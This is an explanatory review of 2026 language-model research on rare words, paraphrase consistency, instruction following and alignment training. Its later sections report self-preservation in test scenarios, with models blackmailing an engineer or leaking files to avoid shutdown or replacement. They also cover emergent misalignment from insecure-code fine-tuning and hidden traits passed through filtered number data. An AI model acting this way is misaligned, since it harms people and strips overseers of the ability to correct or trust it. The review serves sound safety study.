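Rare words can also make grammar judgements less accurate. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) rebuilt minimal pairs with rarer words. On one set of passive sentences, the average accuracy of seven models fell from 80.4% with common words to 65.8% with the rarest, but on some other patterns it did not fall. According to the paper, the drops should not be read as purely a loss of grammatical knowledge, since a rare verb may also be less familiar in the construction being tested.

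Two other studies tested models on rare programming languages. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) asked models to solve 80 short problems in five obscure languages, including Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. The best models solved all 80 in Python. GitHub, the main public site for code, lists 684,596 projects under Python and 2,028 under Brainfuck. Even with the language's documentation in the prompt, no model solved more than about 11% of the problems in any of the five languages.

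Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, repeated the test on four of the languages, this time letting models edit files and run code without limit. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems. Its score on Brainfuck depended heavily on the working conditions.

| Conditions for GPT-5.4 | Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 |
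|---|---|
| Documentation only | 2 |
| Up to five attempts, with the results of running the code | 5 |
| Full tools, but must write Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Full tools, free to choose its method | 79 |

In the last condition, GPT-5.4 usually wrote a Python program that generated the Brainfuck code, which turned a rare task into a common one. It did nearly as well when it wrote the generator in JavaScript or Rust, so the important thing was having a familiar language to work in. A written description of this strategy did not help weaker models by itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of the 80 problems with or without the description, but 64 when it also had a small library of helper code.

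These languages are hard by design, so their rarity only partly explains the models' results. Whitespace, a language made of spaces, tabs and line breaks, has only 125 projects on GitHub, yet four of the six models solved more than 85% of its problems once they had tools. Brainfuck has sixteen times as many projects and was much harder for most of the models. The cipher experiments separate rarity from difficulty better, but they used older models.

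Hand-written rules also fail on rare cases, as the past-tense program failed on "undergo". Such a program is wrong about "undergo" every time, and how often people write "jump" does not affect its accuracy on that word. A language model's accuracy, by contrast, falls as cases get rarer, even when a single rule covers both the common and the rare ones.

### The same question in other words

If a model's knowledge depends on the wording of the text it learned from, rewording a question may change the answer. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. They had GPT-4.1 mini reword each question several times, then used automatic checks to discard any version that changed the meaning or was too close to the original. The models answered without random sampling, so only the wording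 varied.

Average accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 percentage points and never by more than 7.3. But for up to 23% of questions, a model's result on the original wording differed from its most frequent result across the rewordings. The 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 had exactly the same accuracy on one set of factual questions either way, yet 23.1% of its results differed. Accuracy can stay the same because gains and losses cancel, as when ten answers in a hundred go from right to wrong and ten others go from wrong to right.

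The 23% figure needs careful interpretation. On the factual questions, the researchers counted "not attempted" separately from right and wrong, so some of the differences are between a wrong answer and no answer. The smallest Qwen3, with only 0.6 billion weights, got no questions right on one factual set under any wording, yet 9.1% of its results differed. The same model reached 23.3% on the mathematics problems, where every result was either right or wrong. For GPT-4.1, among the strongest models tested, 3.1% and 4.9% of results differed on the two mathematics sets, and 13.9% and 9.1% on the factual ones.

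Some of the rewordings were also faulty. Human checkers agreed that the rewording asked the same thing as the original in 92.4% of the cases they examined from one mathematics set. A stricter filter raised agreement to about 97.7% and lowered GPT-4.1's figure on that set from 3.1% to 2.0%. Much of the apparent instability of strong models on school mathematics may therefore come from faulty rewordings. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were generally more consistent. The study did not include the flagship models of late 2026, which are larger and reason more, so their figures are probably lower.

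Faghih and colleagues suggest that equivalent questions activate different associations in a model, so it can hold a fact but retrieve it only under some wordings. Next-word prediction does not directly require a model to give the same answer to two wordings of a question, since each is a separate text to continue. The changes went in both directions, which counts against the idea that models memorised the original test questions.

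As a remedy, the researchers had models write several versions of a question before answering it. They report that this improved accuracy for six of seven models on a subset of the factual questions, but it also made most of the models guess more. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, even though it was instructed to admit when it didn't know. By Artificial Analysis's definition, its hallucination rate rose from 44% to 78%.

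A conventional database gives the same result for the same query every time, but it cannot match differently worded versions of a question unless someone has written a rule that connects them. If it stores "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" as a fixed string, it will find nothing for "Which symbol do chemists use for gold?" without such a rule. A language model handles nearly any wording, so its users see fewer failures. When it does fail, it may return a fluent wrong answer where the database would have returned nothing, and a user who asks only once cannot tell that another wording would have produced a different answer.

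## How reliably models apply rules they are given

Writing a rule in the prompt makes it explicit, but the model still answers by predicting one token after another. Suppose the rule is "approve any pilot with at least 1,000 flight hours". A program compares the pilot's hours with 1,000 and takes one branch or the other, whereas the same sentence in a language model's prompt makes the model more likely to answer "approve" for a pilot who qualifies. The model usually follows the rule, but breaks it when something else in the prompt or the weights favours another answer more strongly.

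### Forbidding the expected word

Researchers can measure this competition by forbidding a word that the model was about to use. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 2,500 prompts with one expected answer, such as "The capital of France is ___". Rana first measured the probability *P*₀ that the model would give the expected word, then told it not to use that word and collected 16 answers per prompt. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of answers when *P*₀ was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more. The fitted curve is

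P(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 *P*₀))

which gives 5% at *P*₀ = 0, 17% at 0.5 and 45% at 1. Individual prompts vary widely around it.

Rana then compared successes and failures among the prompts with the highest *P*₀. Without the instruction, the expected word had a probability of about 0.93 or 0.94 in both groups. The instruction lowered it to 0.22 in the successes but only to 0.86 in the failures. Some of this gap follows from the definition of a failure, which requires the word to appear.

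Naming a forbidden word can prime the model to use it, but this common explanation does not account for most failures. The instruction raised the word's probability in only 27% of failures, and it also did so in 13% of successes. Attention to the forbidden word also explains little, because the model attended more to that word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes.

The successes and failures diverged only in the last six of the model's 28 layers. In those layers, the feed-forward parts, which contain the neurons, promoted the forbidden word more strongly in the failures, and attention suppressed it less. When Rana replaced the activations in these layers with those from a run without the instruction, the word's probability rose by up to 0.38 in the successes. Doing the same in early layers had no effect. This is good evidence that the late layers carry the instruction's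 effect, but it doesn't explain why the effect is stronger for some prompts than others.

Rana's test is unusually hard because each prompt has one good answer, so the model must give a worse one to obey. Avoiding a word that the text does not need is much easier. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) had seven models write marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts under lists of up to 20 requirements. The five open models avoided the listed keywords 75–91% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so more than 99% of the time.

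### Many instructions at once

A model that follows single instructions well may still rarely follow eight together. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models writing tasks with between one and 12 constraints, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a ban on one letter. Ordinary programs checked every constraint. On average, the share of constraints that the models met fell gradually with the number of constraints *k*:

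share met = 72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

At eight constraints, models met about 41% of them, but they met all eight in only 5.7% of cases.

Much of this drop is simple arithmetic. A model that met each constraint 90% of the time, with independent failures, would meet all eight 0.9⁸ of the time, or 43%. Vasileva found that failures were indeed close to independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs of constraints. The exceptions were mostly pairs that depend on the same feature, such as the number of sentences. (The average of 41% can't go straight into this calculation, since 0.41⁸ is under 0.1%. The true figure is higher probably because the average mixes strong models with weak ones.)

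Models always wrote the right number of paragraphs when that was the only constraint, but did so only 40% of the time across the whole test. They avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when given that constraint on its own and 90% of the time across the whole test. In general, compliance fell faster for constraints that a model has to track throughout the text than for those it can satisfy with a single choice.

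Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models. Asking the model to plan first made no consistent difference. Asking it to check and revise its answer, or giving it five attempts, let it handle one or two more constraints. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, at least one of five attempts would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, but the gain was about two-fifths of what this predicts. The texts differed between attempts, but the models tended to fail repeatedly on the same prompts.

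Newer models handle more constraints, as this table of two model families shows.

| Model | Prompts with every constraint met | Number of constraints at which success fell below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.8% | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 23.2% | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.2% | 7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.3% | 2 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 31.6% | 3 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 49.6% | 6 |

Refusals and output limits also explain part of the difference. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the possible tasks they failed, and Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens.

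The constraints in this test are artificial, and those of Purpura and colleagues are closer to what a business might ask for. The models they tested did much better, partly because many of the requirements, such as avoiding contradictions, describe what a model would do anyway. The scoring was also lenient, since a text that half met a requirement counted as a success. Even so, nearly all the models did distinctly worse with more than 15 requirements. An item's position in the list also mattered, whereas a program that checks a text against 20 conditions checks them all equally thoroughly. The Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models followed earlier items more reliably, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better on later ones.

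### Long procedures

Models can also fail at a single rule if they have to apply it many times. In a test from October 2026, Barman and colleagues asked the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. They told it to assume that the answer is yes, read from left to right, and switch to no at the first counterexample. The instructions improved its accuracy on short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones.

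In another test, models were given a rule for adding two numbers one column at a time. At each step, the model adds the last digits of the two numbers and the carry, writes the new digit in front of the answer so far, and removes the last digits. It must also record the state of the calculation after each step. The 32-billion-weight Qwen3 got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 of 100 with 35-digit numbers. Llama 3.1's score fell from 82 to 0.

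Qwen3's records show that it was mostly not following the rule at all, though small slips could produce a similar decline. If every step had the same chance of success, 90% accuracy over five steps would become 0.9⁷, or about 48%, over 35 steps. But only 24 of Qwen3's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record. It removed the last digits properly in more than 99.9% of steps but got the new digit of the answer right in only 14.2%. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote a zero at every step, which would make the total 100,000, and then gave the correct answer, 96,460. It must have found the sum some other way, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with 36 + 59.

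The rule still helped Qwen3 on long sums. At 35 digits, it scored 39% with the rule and 26% when asked only for the answer. The other models almost always did worse with the rule than with the better of two simpler prompts, one asking for the answer alone and one for step-by-step working. The researchers switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode and tested no current flagship model, so the results are weak evidence of how far the newest models could follow such a procedure.

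### Exceptions to exceptions

Laws and insurance policies often contain rules with exceptions that have exceptions of their own. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on such rules, including an invented law on who may fly a spacecraft. Pilots need a licence and at least 500 flight hours. Pilots aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Pilots with at least 1,000 hours are always exempt. In logical form, a pilot meets the requirement if

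(hours ≥ 500 and licence) or (age ≥ 60 and not orbital) or (hours ≥ 1,000)

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence therefore qualifies, because the last condition is true and only one has to be. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected this pilot every time. It got 61 of 68 cases right, and all seven errors were rejections of people who qualified. When the researchers ran those seven cases ten times each, it got all 70 answers wrong, so a majority vote over several runs would not have helped. GPT-5.4 got all 68 cases right.

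The researchers then wrote a more elaborate prompt that told the model to assess each exemption separately and warned it about chains of exceptions.

| Claude Opus 4.6 on 68 cases | Generic prompt | Elaborate prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejected | 7 | 4 |
| Wrongly accepted | 0 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 65% |

The new prompt made the model more likely to grant exemptions, including to people who did not qualify. For example, it accepted applicants with 499 hours where the law requires 500. A programmer can add a missing exemption to code without affecting anyone it doesn't cover, whereas an extra sentence in a prompt can change the model's answer for any applicant. Simpson and colleagues tested only one such prompt on these cases, though, and a better one might have avoided the trade-off.

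Simpson and colleagues, of the company Aethis, compared the models with a rule engine they had built, a program that evaluates the logical form of the law directly. The engine was guaranteed to get every case right, because the answers they counted as correct came from the same rules that it runs. Its perfect score confirms that a program executes its rules consistently, but it cannot show that the rules capture a real law correctly.

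A fairer comparison used 949 cases from nine tasks in LegalBench, a public collection of legal questions. A language model had to extract the facts before the engine could apply the rules. The combination got 94.8% right, against 91.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone and 92.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.4 scored far lower, which the researchers attribute to the format of the prompts. The combination's lead over Sonnet was 29 cases, and 21 of them came from two tasks that the researchers chose because they resembled the nested rules. The two scored nearly the same on the other seven tasks.

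By April 2026, most of the original errors had disappeared. Claude Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 spacecraft cases right with the same prompt, although Anthropic had announced no change to the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 got all 68 right but missed two of 20 harder insurance cases written afterwards. On those harder cases, GPT-5.4 missed one at its default setting, without reasoning first, and none when set to reason briefly. Nested exceptions have therefore become much less of a problem for strong models, especially when they reason. A business that tested a model in March could not have known how it would answer in April, whereas a rule engine gives the same answers until someone edits its rules.

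### Verdicts that do not depend on the rule

A model can also give the right answer without using the rule in its prompt. Companies use language models to judge whether a document or action complies with a regulation, and they usually measure only how often the verdict is right. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) instead changed the rule and kept the case the same. They tested five open models on about 4,000 cases from 20 areas, including data protection and finance.

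| Change to the rule | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Deleted | 5.3% |
| Obligations reversed ("must" became "must not") | 7.0% |
| Replaced with a rule from another area | 8.2% |

These averages include Llama Guard, a safety filter that answered "compliant" to almost everything and was right about half the time. The four general-purpose models were right 90–92% of the time when given the rule, and their accuracy without it was within four points of that.

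The researchers attribute much of this to easy cases. If a document describes a company selling medical records without consent, a model can find a violation without a rule in its prompt. To test this, they selected the cases each model got right with the rule and wrong without it. Replacing the rule with an unrelated one changed 73–100% of the verdicts in these cases, so the models did use the rule when the case alone did not settle the answer.

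That conclusion needs some caution. The researchers selected these cases because their verdicts had already changed once, and the model may have been undecided on some of them, so that any change to the prompt would have changed its verdict. The rate was clearly higher than chance would produce for only one of the four general-purpose models.

The main test probably also understates how much models use rules, because its prompts cut each rule off after 300 characters and may have lost the part that mattered. On contract questions, where the excerpt gives away the answer less easily, 31.8% of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3's verdicts changed, compared with 8.1% in the main test. Asking models to quote the relevant clause before answering did not improve any model's accuracy, and it lowered one model's accuracy by 2.8 points on the cases where verdicts never changed.

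The risk is greatest when a rule changes. A model that has learned from its training text what data protection law usually requires may keep applying the old rule after a company puts the new one in the prompt. Models sometimes made the same mistake with altered arithmetic. A company can't detect this from a high score on cases decided under the old rule, but it can edit the rule and check whether the verdicts change where they should. A deleted rule is easy to notice in a rule engine because the engine has nothing left to evaluate.

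### Instructions to agents

Agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools, have to follow instructions over many steps. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on tasks in simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Slack. In one example, a woman asks the agent to reply to her husband's email and suggest a new time for dinner. A standing instruction also requires the agent to text him afterwards, asking him to check his email. The researchers scored the agent separately on the woman's request and the standing instruction.

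GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 70.0% of tasks in its strongest set-up. In the tasks with added instructions, 30.6% of all failed attempts did the job correctly but broke an instruction. The researchers built these tasks by taking ones an older model could do and adding instructions until that model failed, so ordinary requests should produce fewer failures of this kind.

The models' weaknesses differed. Gemini 3.8 Flash broke 1.8% of instructions about the order of actions, and GPT-6 Astra broke 1.1% of those about when to ask a question or go ahead. Instructions about how to work, such as avoiding redundant tool calls, were harder, and even the best model on these, GLM 5.2, broke 10.0% of them.

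In some tasks, the agent needed information that only the user had, such as the preferred time for dinner. The prompt told agents to ask for anything they could not find in the apps. In 29.5% of attempts, the agent finished without any reply from the user, and only 4.7% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 50.5% of the others. The newest models again varied widely, with GPT-6 Astra consulting the user in 96.2% of attempts and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 47.7%.

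Agents were also inconsistent. Two runs of the same model on the same task with the same software ended differently 21.7% of the time. The average success rate was 49.2%, but agents succeeded in all three runs on only 32.9% of tasks.

Strong recent models have largely stopped using words that a prompt forbids, at least where the text does not need them. They can also handle more simultaneous instructions and deeper exceptions than models from a year earlier, though they still fail when there are too many of either. Studies of long procedures, and of whether models base verdicts on the supplied rule, used older open models, so it is unknown whether recent models have improved at either. Models still have difficulty with instructions that apply throughout a task, partly because tasks can be long. The reference solutions in MultiVerse take a median of 17 tool calls. An agent that obeyed a standing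 instruction at 99% of its steps, with independent slips, would complete 17 steps without breaking it only 84% of the time.

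## Shaping behaviour by training on examples and on written principles

An instruction in a prompt affects only one conversation, so developers who want to change a model's behaviour in every conversation usually fine-tune it on examples. Many rules can fit the same examples, as addition and Kripke's "quus" both fit some of the same sums, so the examples alone do not determine which rule the model learns.

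### One set of examples, two sets of values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, fine-tuned two copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the same chat transcripts, in which the assistant expresses preferences such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. A person might give these answers because they value affordability, favour American products, or simply like those cheeses.

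Before identical fine-tuning, the two copies had trained on different background documents. One set attributed the cheese preferences to a belief in affordability, and the other to pro-American values. After the fine-tuning, the copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on the pro-American documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

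A calculation with invented numbers illustrates why the background matters. Suppose a learner considers four explanations of the assistant's choices and sees ten choices, all for the same kind of cheese. Each explanation's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the chance it gave to those ten choices:

P(explanation | choices) ∝ P(choices | explanation) × P(explanation)

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of the ten choices | Probability after |
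|---|---|---|---|
| Values affordable things | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Favours American things | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Likes only these cheeses | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Has no preference | 0.5 | 1/1,024 | about 0 |

The examples rule out the explanation that fits them badly but leave the relative probabilities of the other three unchanged. Fine-tuning does not literally carry out this calculation, but the experiment's results were close to what the calculation would predict. Copies of the model trained on the documents but not on the cheese transcripts generalised less well, so the examples mattered too.

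Developers can also teach the wrong rule by accident. Researchers at Google DeepMind wanted Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a question was unclear, so they wrote examples in which it did. The model then asked for clarification all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but the pattern was far too common in the data. If nearly every training question is unclear, "ask when the question is unclear" and "always ask" have nearly the same loss. Similarly, matching a verb to its subject and matching it to the nearest noun often have nearly the same loss.

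### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

The rule a model learns can be much broader than its examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code, using 6,000 examples that never warned the user about the security holes. The fine-tuned GPT-4o then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means roughly that a model acts against human interests or its developers' intentions.

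The model still answered most questions normally. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected and 6% of the time on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance. Betley's team, which first reported the effect in *Emergent Misalignment*, also trained a model on nearly the same insecure code but gave the code a harmless purpose, such as teaching a security course. That model showed little of the broad misbehaviour. What the model learned therefore depended on both the code and the assistant's apparent reason for writing it.

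By late 2026, researchers had proposed several explanations. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that the evidence for each comes from a different mix of models, data and training methods, which makes the explanations hard to test against one another.

One explanation is that the model already represents a reckless or malicious character, and that fine-tuning strengthens it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such a character in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The model read identical answers after two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and Nadaf recorded how its activations differed. Even before any harmful fine-tuning, the differences lay in similar directions for four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions during harmful fine-tuning reduced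 the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This is good evidence that the directions can produce misalignment, but blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the block may have prevented much more than the spread of misalignment. Nadaf's model also did not reproduce the original contrast, giving misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after training on the educational version.

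Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that a model fine-tuned on harmful examples switches to an evil character. They measured how far each of 822 test questions lay, in the original model's activations, from the average of the harmful training examples. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to this average, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data. Models prompted to act evil did not show this pattern. Presenting the same harmful content as code instead of advice roughly halved the misalignment. The correlation is somewhat overstated, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best-performing layer of each model.

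*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises another explanation, that a general tendency to misbehave is more stable and has a lower loss than one restricted to a single task. On this view, a model learns to misbehave everywhere because it is harder to learn to misbehave only in code.

In the newest explanation, misalignment can arise without harmful training data. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-weight Qwen3.6 model on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. When the training questions were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong. The fine-tuned models wrote wrong answers but still gave the right ones a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. The researchers suggest that this inconsistency causes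 the misalignment.

They then taught the model false versions of 12 recent news facts using two sets of examples. The first set came from a model told to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. The second set described a world in which the fact was true. Training on the second set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and the model also came to believe the false facts more fully. The second set led to less misalignment even when the model's remaining belief in the truth was equally strong, so disbelief in the false facts cannot be the whole cause of the misalignment.

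These explanations may be partly compatible, since fine-tuning could strengthen an existing character most on questions that resemble the training data. A complete account also has to explain why framing matters so much. Framing insecure code as part of a security course made it mostly harmless to train on, and a coherent story had a similar but weaker effect for false facts. The cheese experiment suggests that a model learns different general rules from the same examples when it has a different explanation for them.

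The framing effect also makes dangerous training data hard to detect. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any false-fact dataset, although it caught most examples of openly harmful medical and financial advice. Testing the finished model can also miss problems. Domingues and colleagues compared eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. They also describe earlier work in which, after some remedies, the model passed standard tests but still misbehaved on prompts resembling its training data.

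### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also learn a trait from data that never mention it. Cloud, Le and colleagues call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). In a typical experiment, a "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues lists of numbers like 845, 778, 982. A "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on these numbers and becomes more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

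Misalignment can also pass from one model to another through number sequences. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it generate number sequences. They removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, but a student model trained on the rest could still become misaligned.

A short calculation suggests how this is possible. Suppose the teacher's weights are the student's weights plus a small change *d*, which carries the trait. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *Jd*, where *J* contains the slope of every output with respect to every weight. If the student trains to reduce half the squared difference, a step of size *η* changes its weights by *η* *J*ᵀ*Jd*. Multiplying this by *d* shows whether the step goes towards the teacher:

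*d*ᵀ(*η* *J*ᵀ*Jd*) = *η* |*Jd*|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so a small enough step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. This guarantee does not hold for a student with different starting weights, because its slopes are different. Real students are also trained on sampled text instead of exact outputs, so the calculation explains only part of what happens.

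The effect extends beyond numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model that loved a particular animal paraphrased ordinary text. Training on the paraphrases raised a student's preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in eight new kinds of task, but the strength of the transfer varied. On a summarisation task, a preference for whales passed to the student nearly 100% of the time and a preference for giraffes not at all. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), a preference the student learned from numbers also changed which animals an image generator drew when the generator used the student to process its prompts.

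Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect in open-weight models to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. A July 2026 reply, cited in *Subliminal Steering* (2026), reports that the effect occurs at every LoRA size given enough data and suitable settings. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This suggests that the signal depends on the details of the weights and not on the meaning of the text.

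This is a practical risk because developers often train models on text that other models wrote, and reading this text or filtering it for harmful content can miss such a signal. But the original experiments mostly used simple traits such as favourite animals. The teacher and student also usually had to share an underlying model, so the risk seems greatest when a company trains a model on the output of a closely related one.

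### From constitutions to training documents

Examples leave much open, so developers also use written principles in training. In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles and then trains on the improved answers. In another stage, a model judges which answers follow the principles better, and its judgements serve as the reward. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, teaches a model to reason about the text of a safety specification before answering. OpenAI includes the specification in the prompt when generating the training answers and removes it before training, so the model has to learn its content. In both methods, the written principles mainly determine which examples the model sees and which answers earn a reward.

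Model spec midtraining, the method behind the cheese experiment, uses the principles earlier and more directly:

1. The developer writes a model specification, a document stating how the model should behave and why.
2. A language model writes many documents that discuss the specification, such as memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies.
3. The model trains on these documents by next-word prediction, as in pretraining.
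4. The model then trains on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour.

Li, Wichers and colleagues tested the method on what they call agentic misalignment. In the test, a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that the company may replace it, and can do something harmful to prevent this, such as leaking confidential files. The specification explained why fear of replacement can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were short conversations without tools, so the test was very different from the fine-tuning data.

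| Training | Misaligned actions, Qwen2.5 | Misaligned actions, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning, as in deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Specification documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, each with 32 billion weights, did far better when trained on both documents and demonstrations than on either alone. Without the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times as many demonstrations to match its performance with them. Qwen3 needed 10 times as many with written reasoning and 60 times as many without it.

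The advantage may not last with more training, though. When the researchers gave Qwen3 up to 80,000 demonstrations with reasoning, its misalignment approached zero with or without the documents, so only a harder test could show whether the documents still helped. The study also covered only one kind of misalignment, and The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* notes that the researchers did not test whether the effect persists after reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that developers use heavily.

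Other studies give reasons to doubt that training on documents about good behaviour always has broad or lasting effects. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes training one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action in fictional scenarios, and another copy on documents about AIs that choose the wrong one. The two differed in the expected way on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. After training on mathematics, coding and reasoning, they showed no consistent difference in realistic conversations or agent tasks, and the copy trained on the bad examples sometimes behaved better. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) found that a model trained on documents about compassion scored 77% on a test of concern for animals, against 40% for ordinary instruction training, but the advantage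 disappeared after 5,000 unrelated training samples.

The results may conflict because the documents and the training that followed them differed. OpenAI's documents showed AIs making choices, while those of Li, Wichers and colleagues explained a set of principles, which the demonstrations then reinforced. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so its result suggests that documents alone are not enough.

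### Teaching the reasons for an action

Anthropic has tried both documents and demonstrations on its own models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, started from the finding that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the safety training had a gap because it consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. In situations this training did not cover, the models seemed to fall back on what they had learned in pretraining about AIs in stories. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

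The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which it always refused the unethical option, but this lowered the average rate of misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers to the scenarios with added instructions that encouraged ethical reflection, and removed the instructions before training. The actions in the new answers were just as good as before but better explained, and training on the best version lowered the rate to about 3%.

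A 3-million-token dataset that looked much less like the test lowered the rate of misbehaviour to about 1%, a result that had taken about 85 million tokens of scenarios closer to the test. In this "difficult advice" dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model itself is never tempted to misbehave. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's published specification for Claude. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

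Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs also reduced blackmail, from 65% to 19%. In a test on a smaller model, the improvement from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The OpenAI result shows that such improvements may not last through other kinds of reinforcement learning.

These results come from a company and cover a few scenarios, and Kutasov and colleagues state that they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss. They also found a gap between the beliefs the trained models attributed to Claude and the beliefs they reported as their own, a reminder that a model can know a specification without acting on it.

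Google DeepMind's trial on Gemini 3 Flash produced similar results with more difficulty. The researchers wrote a list of desired traits, trained the model on documents describing a Gemini with those traits, and then fine-tuned it on conversations that showed them. The conversations brought mild to significant improvements on all four behaviour tests, including one in which the model plays a therapist whose client tries to get it to agree with delusions. The documents helped on most of the tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts, some of which badly damaged the model's abilities. Early versions could name the traits much better than before but did not reliably show them in conversation. The researchers suspect that training on a bare list of traits makes a model force them into every reply, and their best document explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to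 follow them.

### Bare rules, explained rules and longer lists

Li, Wichers and colleagues tested directly whether explanations help. They wrote three specifications around the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second added the reasons and values behind each rule, and the third divided the rules into many subrules and was as long as the second. The models went through the same two stages of training, with equal amounts of text for each specification.

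Both longer specifications led to fewer misaligned actions than the bare rules. The researchers also counted how often a model misused its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. For example, a model might claim that deleting it would break a rule against irreversible actions.

| Specification | Misuse of rules, Qwen2.5 | Misuse of rules, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five bare rules | 20% | 6% |
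| Five rules with many subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

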